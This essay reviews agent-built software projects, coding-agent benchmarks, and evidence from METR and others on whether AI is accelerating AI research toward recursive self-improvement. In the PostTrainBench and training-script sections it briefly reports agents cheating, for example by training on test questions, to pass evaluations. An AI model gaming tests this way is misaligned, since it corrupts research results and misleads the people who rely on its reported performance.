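In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a much larger rewrite from February 2026. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

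The agents generated 140 million tokens. The finished compiler makes up less than 1% of that, assuming roughly ten tokens a line. The rest was reasoning, commands, tests, and code that the agents later replaced.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' work. No agent planned the whole project, and each usually picked the next obvious problem.

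This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was effectively one giant task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them moving again with GCC, the standard open-source C compiler:

1. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
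2. If the kernel ran, the new compiler had handled its files correctly.
3. If the kernel failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault.
4. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files.

Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents had to search for those too.

The compiler can't make the 16-bit program that starts Linux on x86 processors small enough. Its version takes up over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32, so it uses GCC for that step. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a runnable file, were still buggy. GCC produces faster programs even with all its optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because new features kept breaking old ones.

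The agents designed most of the compiler's internal structure. Carlini specified some of it, including the type of intermediate form it translates C into, but not the details. One agent merged duplicate code, and another criticised the design and restructured it. Carlini rates the result as reasonable, but nowhere near the work of an expert Rust programmer. Opus 4.6 is now several releases old, and the compiler its predecessor wrote couldn't compile any large project.

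### A browser whose owner has never read its code

*AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes a project with even less human design. In early October 2026, the developer Senko Rašić asked Claude to build a web browser from scratch and listed sites that had to work, such as the BBC and Wikipedia. Rašić gave no technical input, and answered Claude's technical questions by telling it to do whatever it recommended.

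After seven weeks the browser had about 400,000 lines of Rust, plus 500,000 lines of tests. The work used the spare capacity of a $100-a-month subscription and would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at normal prices. Rašić uses the browser for everyday reading. It handles complex JavaScript apps poorly because they rely on many browser functions that Claude is still adding.

Claude used Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, in place of a detailed specification. It was not allowed to copy Chromium's code, but it could write a small test page, see how Chromium displayed it, and reproduce that behaviour. All 2,745 elements of a BBC page now appear within two pixels of where Chromium puts them.

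The project nearly failed in its first days. Claude started many agents in parallel, each on a different feature. They edited the same files and spent much of their time resolving conflicts. Rašić then limited the work to one feature and one agent at a time, and it has gone smoothly since.

Line counts are a poor way to judge such projects. In January 2026 the company Cursor had thousands of agents write a browser of about 1.6 million lines. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that one programmer responded by using a single agent to build a basic browser in three days, with 20,000 lines of code.

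### Two attempts at PostgreSQL

Michael Malis, who had run very large installations of the database PostgreSQL (Postgres), tried both designing a new version and translating the old one. In his first attempt, in April 2026, agents wrote Postgres in Rust from scratch. He reported in *pgrust* that after two weeks they had 250,000 lines, which passed a third of Postgres's own regression tests, which developers keep to check that later changes don't break old behaviour.

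Feng reports in *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* that Malis ran up to 20 agents in parallel and announced a 96% pass rate in early May, but dropped this version in June. For the second attempt, a conventional tool mechanically translated the C source into Rust, and Claude then rewrote and checked the result in about a thousand pieces. After 13 days, the new version had 2.4 million lines and passed all 46,066 queries in the core test suite.

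Feng concludes that the rewrite failed and the translation succeeded. "Failed" seems too harsh for a program that reached 96% in about a month, though the last 4% may well have been the hardest. The translation is also weaker evidence about how well agents design software, because most of its internal structure came from Postgres. According to the project's README, *pgrust* is meant to make Postgres easier to change internally, and that work has only begun.

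Passing the tests doesn't make pgrust safe to use. The public test run executes queries one after another and turns off the setting that forces data onto the disk, so it doesn't check what happens when many people use the database at once or when the power fails. According to its README, pgrust isn't ready for production.

Malis has since tested much more heavily. In *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, Luu lists several bugs that this testing found in Postgres itself, including an overflow in its money type and memory errors in the code that loads dictionaries. A translation copies the original's bugs, so a test that breaks the translation can also expose a bug in the original.

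### What people supplied

| | C compiler | Browser | pgrust, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Compile Linux, work like GCC | Make the listed sites work | Behave like Postgres 18.3 |
| Tests | Public test suites, and new tests for mistakes Carlini noticed | None; Claude wrote its own | Postgres's own tests |
| Reference program | GCC | Chromium | Postgres and its source code |
| Ground rules | No internet, no outside packages | No copied code or ready-made browser engine; record all sources | Stay compatible with existing Postgres data |
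| Project decisions | Agents' roles, the GCC comparison, checks that block harmful changes | One agent at a time | Drop the first version, translate first |

People wrote little or none of the code, but each of the three projects had a working program to compare it with. Agents could settle small questions by running that program, which is probably why Rašić could stay out of the technical decisions.

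The port of Bun to Rust had the same advantage. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so all of them, about a million checks, ran unchanged against the new version. Willison reports that the port took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices, and that Anthropic has shipped it inside Claude Code since June. Jarred Sumner watched the agents throughout and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Feng counts 19 regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and broke afterward. The port is good evidence that agent-written code can survive heavy use when the tests are thorough and the original team looks after it.

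### When parallel agents help

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared how well an agent rebuilt programs and libraries alone and when it could delegate to parallel subagents, which are extra agents with their own conversations. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about one to five percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Two runs of the same setup differed by about seven points on average, so a user would rarely notice the gain on a single project.

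The gain was larger on hard tasks, but much of it came from extra checking. The researchers showed this by adding one instruction to the lone agent's prompt, telling it to try out every feature of the reference program before writing code. These are the results on 16 hard tasks:

| Model | Tests passed alone | Gain from subagents | Gain from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 6.7 points |
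| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | −1.5 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol stopped as soon as its own checks passed, and the instruction gave most of the improvement that subagents did at a fraction of the cost. GPT-6.1 Sol works for longer before it stops, so neither the instruction nor subagents help it much.

Subagents also benefit from starting with an empty conversation. In one long run, an agent that kept its conversation worked for an hour on syntax highlighting alone, because its notes listed nothing else as unfinished. Six hours later, it had made no progress on the hidden tests. An agent that started afresh on the same code passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

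Teams of agents divide their code more finely than lone agents do, which can help or hurt. In long runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the typical lone agent put everything in one file, while teams wrote about 20. When a team rebuilt the programming language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of those libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent provided it. The team failed 76 tests that the lone agent passed, 69 of them because of this missing access.

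The sceptic might expect this kind of design failure, in which each part could look fine alone while the interface between the parts was missing. The compiler and browser projects had similar trouble when parallel agents had to change the same code, though the agents did well when they could work on separate failures. Willison describes how Cursor dealt with this by having some agents plan, others code, and a judge agent decide when the project was finished.

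### Do agents design code that can grow?

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep building on their own designs. Each of its 36 problems begins with a small program and then adds requirements in stages, with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python code, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and later for three more languages. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every function has to redo much of its work. The requirements describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent has to design the classes itself.

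No agent got through every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of stages. A later ranking by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, gives GPT-6 Astra 16.3%. These scores are low partly because agents must still pass the tests from earlier stages, so an early mistake counts against every later stage until the agent fixes it. Judged only on each stage's new tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28% of stages and GPT-6 Astra passed 32%.

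The researchers also measured how far complexity piles up in a few functions. Each function gets a weight,

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity is roughly the number of branches plus one. "Erosion" is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each, so each weighs 16. It also has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which weighs 200. Its erosion is 200/360, or 56%.

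Erosion averaged 68% in agents' code and 34% in 473 open-source Python projects. It rose over the course of 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects. The researchers also report that it rose five times as fast in agents' code, but they measure the increase per stage of a problem for agents and per saved change for human projects. A stage adds a whole feature, while a saved change may fix a single line, so the true difference in speed could be much smaller.

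Agents can write tidier code if asked. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21%, below the human average. But the share of stages where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and most models' code still got worse from stage to stage.

### Does the next change get harder?

Untidy code matters only if it makes later work harder, and agents already struggle with large changes to code that people wrote. In *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5.2 solved 23% of tasks that required changes across many files, compared with 73% of the single bug reports in SWE-bench Verified.

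In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents series of three changes to make to real Python projects. To isolate the effect of the agents' own code, they had the agents make the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from the agents' own.

Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the gap grew to 14 points. The main cause was mistakes left over from earlier tasks. In 68% of cases the agent's starting code already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. When the starting code passed the earlier tests, agents did about as well on their own code (57%) as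 on the developers' (54%).

The researchers also found that neither the size nor the complexity of an agent's earlier change predicted failure on the next one. So the erosion in SlopCodeBench may be less harmful than it looks, at least for other agents working on the code.

The study covers only three consecutive changes, and the developers' version of a typical change was only 17 lines long. A poor design might become hard to work with only after thirty changes. The two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, were also not among the strongest. Still, the result suggests a simple remedy, which is to refuse any change that breaks an earlier test. Carlini introduced this rule near the end of the compiler project, when new features had begun to break old ones.

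### Can unread code be trusted?

Many programmers object that code nobody has read will eventually become impossible to maintain. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues that owning software requires understanding it, and that people can't hand that understanding to AI. Ewerlöf makes an exception for prototypes and personal software, which would include Rašić's browser.

Rašić (2026), in *We're all bad at writing software*, replies that people are bad at this too. Rašić argues that good software comes from sound practices, such as exhaustive testing, rather than from its author's intellect. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, takes a middle position, arguing that people no longer need to read every line, but that every change needs some review and a person who is responsible for the decision to ship it.

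The browser only weakly supports Rašić's reply. It hasn't collapsed at 400,000 lines, but it is two months old, has one regular user and saves nothing to disk, so a fault in it would often do no harm. Databases give more reason for caution. Feng points out that Postgres's developers misunderstood for 20 years how Linux reports disk errors, and no test revealed the mistake. Much of what they know about such failures is in old emails and people's memories, so an agent wouldn't learn it by translating the code.

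Models can also write more code than they can check. Luu finds that this gap is growing because each new model can write larger projects, while models' ability to verify them improves more slowly.

Formal verification proves mathematically that code has a stated property for every input the statement covers, including inputs nobody thought to test, and a computer checks the proof. It used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took around 20 person-years.

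In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. The proofs cover security properties, and in some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. For example, one proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, whatever the input, up to a set size.

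These proofs weaken the case for reading every line, since a person can check a short statement of what the code guarantees and leave the rest to the proof checker. But somebody still has to choose the right statement. It is easy to state that `PageArchive` never crashes, but harder to state that it keeps each page for as long as its user would want. The proofs also don't show that the code will be easy to change, and they cover libraries, which are usually far smaller than a browser or a database.

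### Programs with no original

No project has yet shown that agents can invent the outer interface of a large program without an existing program to imitate, and then keep the program working for years without anyone reading the code. Amazon's new emulator of its cloud services, which a swarm of agents wrote in three weeks with 29,684 saved changes, also has an original to match. Graham Dumpleton's Muru, a new web server for Python, has a more original design, and AI may have done much of the work. But Dumpleton says he still relies on his 20 years of experience with such servers to decide what isn't good enough yet.

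Some evidence suggests that agents can redesign a program's internals. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) tests them on rethinking the live-collaboration system of Proof, a document editor that kept crashing. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, between two senior engineers who scored 89 and 96, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63. The benchmark uses only one program, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would do this well.

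Rewrites also have to keep up with the programs they copy. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the download tool curl, looked at several agent-written versions of it in Rust. In a post that Willison quotes, Stenberg says curl's developers fixed a little over 200 bugs during the roughly three weeks the agents were working, and none of the rewrites had those fixes.

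## Whether AI that writes software can write its successors

The sceptic argues that AI cannot write a successor to today's models because the successor would be a complex program, and AI cannot write complex programs. The claim that AI cannot write complex programs is much weaker than it was in 2021, now that one agent has built 15 of 17 small projects from an empty folder and a team of agents has written a C compiler. It is also doubtful that a successor would be a complex program, because most of what makes a language model work is not code that anyone writes.

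### What a new model is made of

A finished model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers set by training, and a fairly small program that does arithmetic with them. To produce a better model, a company needs code that runs the training, data to train on, ideas for improving the method, experiments that test those ideas, computing power, and evaluations that show whether the result is better.

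In the days of Codex, the writer Gwern Branwen argued against sceptics that deep-learning code is short because the complexity is in the weights. Karpathy's minGPT, a small version of the design behind ChatGPT, takes fewer than 300 lines. Some of the field's biggest advances, such as the shortcut connections that let researchers train much deeper networks, added one to three lines to existing programs.

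Branwen considered ordinary software harder. The pop-up previews on Branwen's website went through eight complete rewrites, and the eighth closely resembled the first. Each version was easy to write, but it took years of use to find out what the previews should do. Branwen concluded that a code-writing AI might be almost useless for maintaining software but still enormously valuable for picking out good changes to a learning algorithm.

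Agents now fix bugs and write browsers, but METR found in October 2026 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A three-line improvement to training is easy to type but hard to find among the countless three-line changes that do nothing or do harm.

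The short programs also train only small models. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, with 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of them, and software handled nearly all of them without much human help. Software that can do this is large, private and full of special cases, much like the company code that agents still handle badly.

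The sceptic therefore has a limited point about training systems. A company doesn't rewrite its training system for each model. An agent working on a successor starts with the existing system and changes one piece at a time, which is closer to fixing a bug than to writing a database.

The remaining ingredients depend much less on coding. Suppose a researcher suspects that a small change to the training method would let a model learn as much from half the data. Coding the change takes an hour, and testing it on a small model takes a day. Many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, so the researcher repeats the test at several sizes over the next few weeks. Then somebody has to decide whether the gain is real and whether to risk the change in a very expensive training run. An assistant that only writes code saves the researcher an hour. It would save much more if it could also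 propose changes and interpret the results, but it would still have to wait for the chips to run the tests.

How well a model writes large programs is limited evidence of whether it can write its successors. It might find a valuable three-line change despite struggling with large programs, or write them well and never find such a change.

### Invented names in a training run

Invented functions now play only a small part in this dispute. If an agent calls a nonexistent function near the start of a training script, Python stops within seconds and the agent fixes the line. A late mistake costs more:

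```python
train(model, data)            # runs for ten hours
torch.save_checkpoint(model)  # no such function
```

Python looks up the second name only when training has finished, so the program stops before it saves anything and wastes ten hours of computing. Engineers guard against this by first doing a very short run that includes the save, and by saving regularly during the long run, and an agent can do the same.

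A laboratory's internal libraries are a more likely source of invented names. They change quickly and don't appear in public training data, and models invent more names when they have rarely seen the real ones. But an agent inside the laboratory can read the source code, and the laboratory can train its models on that code.

A mistake in code that calls only real functions can do more damage than a call to one that doesn't exist. Suppose an agent misuses a function that splits data into training and test sets, and some of the test questions end up in the training set. The script runs without errors, and the idea being tested looks like an improvement when it isn't. The company might then use that idea in a large training run. Agents that cheat to pass tests create the same risk, because a research result can't be trusted if the evaluation behind it is flawed.

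### How far faster coding speeds up research

Unlike the sceptic, some people argue that because AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it, those companies do research faster and get better AI sooner, which speeds up the research again. People call this loop recursive self-improvement. *The Codex Skeptic FAQ* described a weak form of it years ago, when the gain was a few minutes saved on an unfamiliar API.

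The first step of that argument runs into a bottleneck. If coding is a fraction f of the work, and AI makes coding s times faster while everything else takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a 100-day project includes 40 days of coding, coding ten times faster cuts those 40 days to four. The other 60 days remain, so the project takes 64 days, a speed-up of about 1.6. If coding took 90 of the 100 days, the project would shrink to 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3.

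| Coding's share of the work | Coding 10 times faster | Coding 100 times faster | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If coding takes 40% of the time needed to develop a new AI model, even instant coding would not double the pace of development. Once AI codes fairly fast, coding's actual share of development time therefore matters more than further gains in coding speed.

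The formula assumes that people carry out the same projects as before, with the same amount of code in each, which is probably wrong for AI research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and each result needed a fixed amount of code, their code output could at most have doubled. With code per result also fixed, an eightfold rise would require coding to have taken at least 87.5% of their time. More likely, researchers now use code in place of other work, or much of the new code has little value.

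Kwa used a standard economic model that allows for such substitution:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and a researcher produces eight times as much code with no change in other work, the researcher gets √8 ≈ 2.8 times as much done.

This estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved most of their coding time to other research, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times the code. This gives a researcher speed-up of 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers will have moved more of their time into coding, so AI need only have made coding about five times faster, and the speed-up is 2.91.

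The quality of the code matters more. AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In a 2025 trial by METR, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with it. Correcting for a factor in the middle of that range lowers the estimate to about two.

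People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa has seen colleagues redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. If half of Anthropic's new code were nearly worthless and the rest were 1.5 times as long as necessary, the eightfold increase would amount to about 2.7 times as much useful code, and a researcher would get only 1.6 times as much done. Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

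If a company's researchers work 2.8 times as fast, its research speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need chips. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on computing power to the power 0.45. Under this rule, research would go 1.8 times as fast, and researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double its pace.

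### Developers' output outside the laboratories

Experiments on ordinary programmers would be a useful check on these models, but the best one is out of date. In a 2025 trial, METR gave experienced open-source developers tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI. With AI they were 19% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR began a new experiment to see what had changed, but developers now rely on AI so heavily that they refused to work without it. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that METR considered the new data too compromised to be reliable, so the 18% productivity gain that people quote from that experiment is not an established result.

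In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. They reported a larger gain in speed, about threefold. Looking back, they put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these answers. One good reason is the earlier trial, in which developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

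Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output directly and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. If we treat the first figure as a 2.8-fold rise in coding speed, the bottleneck formula gives 1.3 times the releases when coding is about 36% of the work. This is only a rough match, because 180% is the largest effect in the study and activity isn't the same as speed.

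A software release may also wait for reviewers, lawyers or a marketing date, and a company can put more into each release instead of releasing more often. An AI company can use an improvement to its training method as soon as it trusts the result. But AI researchers may have to wait weeks for thousands of chips, which most app developers never do. The study is a good reason not to treat lines of code as progress, but it doesn't show how much of the extra code at AI companies turns into better models.

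### How much AI research do agents already do?

According to Kwa, AI now writes almost all of the code at Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, Alphabet said that AI wrote half of Google's new code. A large share is weak evidence that AI can do research, since the remaining code may contain the important decisions.

Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to research. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites the company's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The rise is fast, but its significance depends on what Anthropic counts as leading. Patel also cites OpenAI figures showing that the top tenth of its researchers by AI use went from about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This shows researchers' demand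 for the agents but doesn't measure how much the research improved.

Benchmarks can test, without relying on a company's definitions, whether agents improve models. RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, compares agents with human experts on open-ended research engineering tasks, giving both the same amount of time. The best agents of that year scored four times as high as the experts when given two hours per task, but only half as high when given 32 hours. Agents were good at trying many ideas quickly, but people made better use of the extra time. Those models are now very old, and agents can now work productively for much longer.

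PostTrainBench tests a task closer to building a successor. It gives an agent a small model that has only learned to predict text, one powerful chip and ten hours to turn the model into a useful assistant. In early 2026, the best agent's models averaged about 23% on the tests, compared with 51% for the makers' own versions. But agents sometimes beat the makers when they could concentrate on one skill. On a test of calling software functions, an agent's version of a small Google model scored 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. Some agents also cheated, for example by training on the test questions.

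Anthropic runs an internal test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August report, gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model. The later Mythos model scored below the earlier one, so differences of a few points probably mean little. The unreleased model's lead is larger, and it shows that results for public models can understate what a laboratory has available for its own research.

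### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

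The public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

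The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later acceleration look greater than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Even if the company has sped up, AI is not necessarily the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its original level.

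Readers can't check that attribution because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks matter most to whether AI can write its successors, because they determine how much faster coding can speed up the rest of the research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

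METR had some protection against pressure. Its only compensation from Anthropic was free use of its models, and it could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

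The estimate surprised some people who follow AI progress closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while Anthropic's September estimate was at least 1.5 times. In April, the company had described the acceleration as well short of a doubling.

### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

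When Anthropic filed to go public, it said it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't confirm that AI has already doubled the pace.

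METR thinks Anthropic was slow to recognise the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's previous risk report, six months earlier, had relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and said the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate R&D before fully automating it. The sceptic's argument has the same weakness, because AI can speed up work on its successor long before it can write one alone.

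### What a doubling would require

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra works this out in four steps:

1. A model's capability depends on computing power and on the algorithms that use it. If computing power grows no faster than before, the algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double progress overall.
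2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, research speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour, so labour has to rise by the square of two to three, which is roughly four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour.
4. After several months of accelerated progress, the required labour speed-up might be about tenfold.

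Cotra describes a tenfold speed-up as each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, and stresses that the number is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, of twelvefold, but METR's own work shows that self-reports are weak evidence.

Cotra's tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with AI that helps only with code. Under Kwa's model, if coding is half of the work, a tenfold researcher speed-up would require a hundredfold increase in code, and under the bottleneck formula it would be impossible. If Cotra is right, AI must already be doing much of the non-coding work, such as designing experiments and interpreting results. If AI does little of that work, either the tenfold figure is too high or something else explains part of METR's result.

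METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely performance on them reflects broader ability. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes fast progress harder to measure. Kinniment and colleagues report the same difficulty with METR's tests of skills relevant to AI research.

### Does each improvement speed up the next?

One doubling of the pace doesn't guarantee another. Suppose AI's capability doubles in 12 months, and each further doubling takes twice as much research as the last because the easy ideas are gone. If each doubling also makes research 2.5 times as fast, the second takes 9.6 months and the third takes 7.7. At that rate, an endless series of doublings would fit into five years, although physical limits would end it earlier. If each doubling makes research only 1.5 times as fast, the second takes 16 months and the third takes 21,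 so progress slows down.

The number of chips affects which of these happens. If labour and computing power matter equally and the chips stay the same, making research 2.5 times as fast requires 6.25 times as much effective labour at every doubling. A company that adds chips needs a smaller increase in labour.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees too little evidence that a feedback loop could continue through many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is late by the standards of this debate. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had expected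 human-level AI to take another three decades.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, put the chance above 50%. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that faster research would then remove current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data. He and his colleagues had changed their forecasts earlier that month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their rough definition, a company has one when it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

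The group changed its forecasts in response to METR's report, because an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times is five months ahead of its own *AI 2027* scenario. The new forecasts therefore depend heavily on the 80% attribution, which nobody outside Anthropic and METR can examine.

Patel reached a similar view for different reasons. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord has objected that AI has automated proofs but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions. Patel replies that AI research depends less on such questions than mathematics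 does, because mathematicians want to understand, while AI companies mainly want methods that train better models, even if nobody knows why they work.

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers already knew its central technique, attention, before a 2017 paper introduced the transformer, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that somebody could have invented it two years earlier. Persistent agents that combine known ideas might find other designs that people have overlooked.

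This is a good answer to Karpathy's complaint that agents are bad at code nobody has written before. Many new designs are combinations of old parts, and agents can try far more of them than people can. But a computer can check a proof with little computation and near certainty, whereas testing a training idea takes more computation and gives a noisy result that may not hold for a larger model. An agent that produces a thousand plausible ideas a day still has to choose a few to test at full size. Patel (2026) also accepts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models' limited ability to learn on the job makes them less productive.

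A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates, but for a much broader milestone than automating AI research. In April and May 2026, before METR's assessment, the institute asked the panel when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) said 2047. The panel could still be right even if a company automated its AI research in 2027, provided the automated researchers then needed two decades to master the other occupations. Patel and Kokotajlo think they would need a few years at most.
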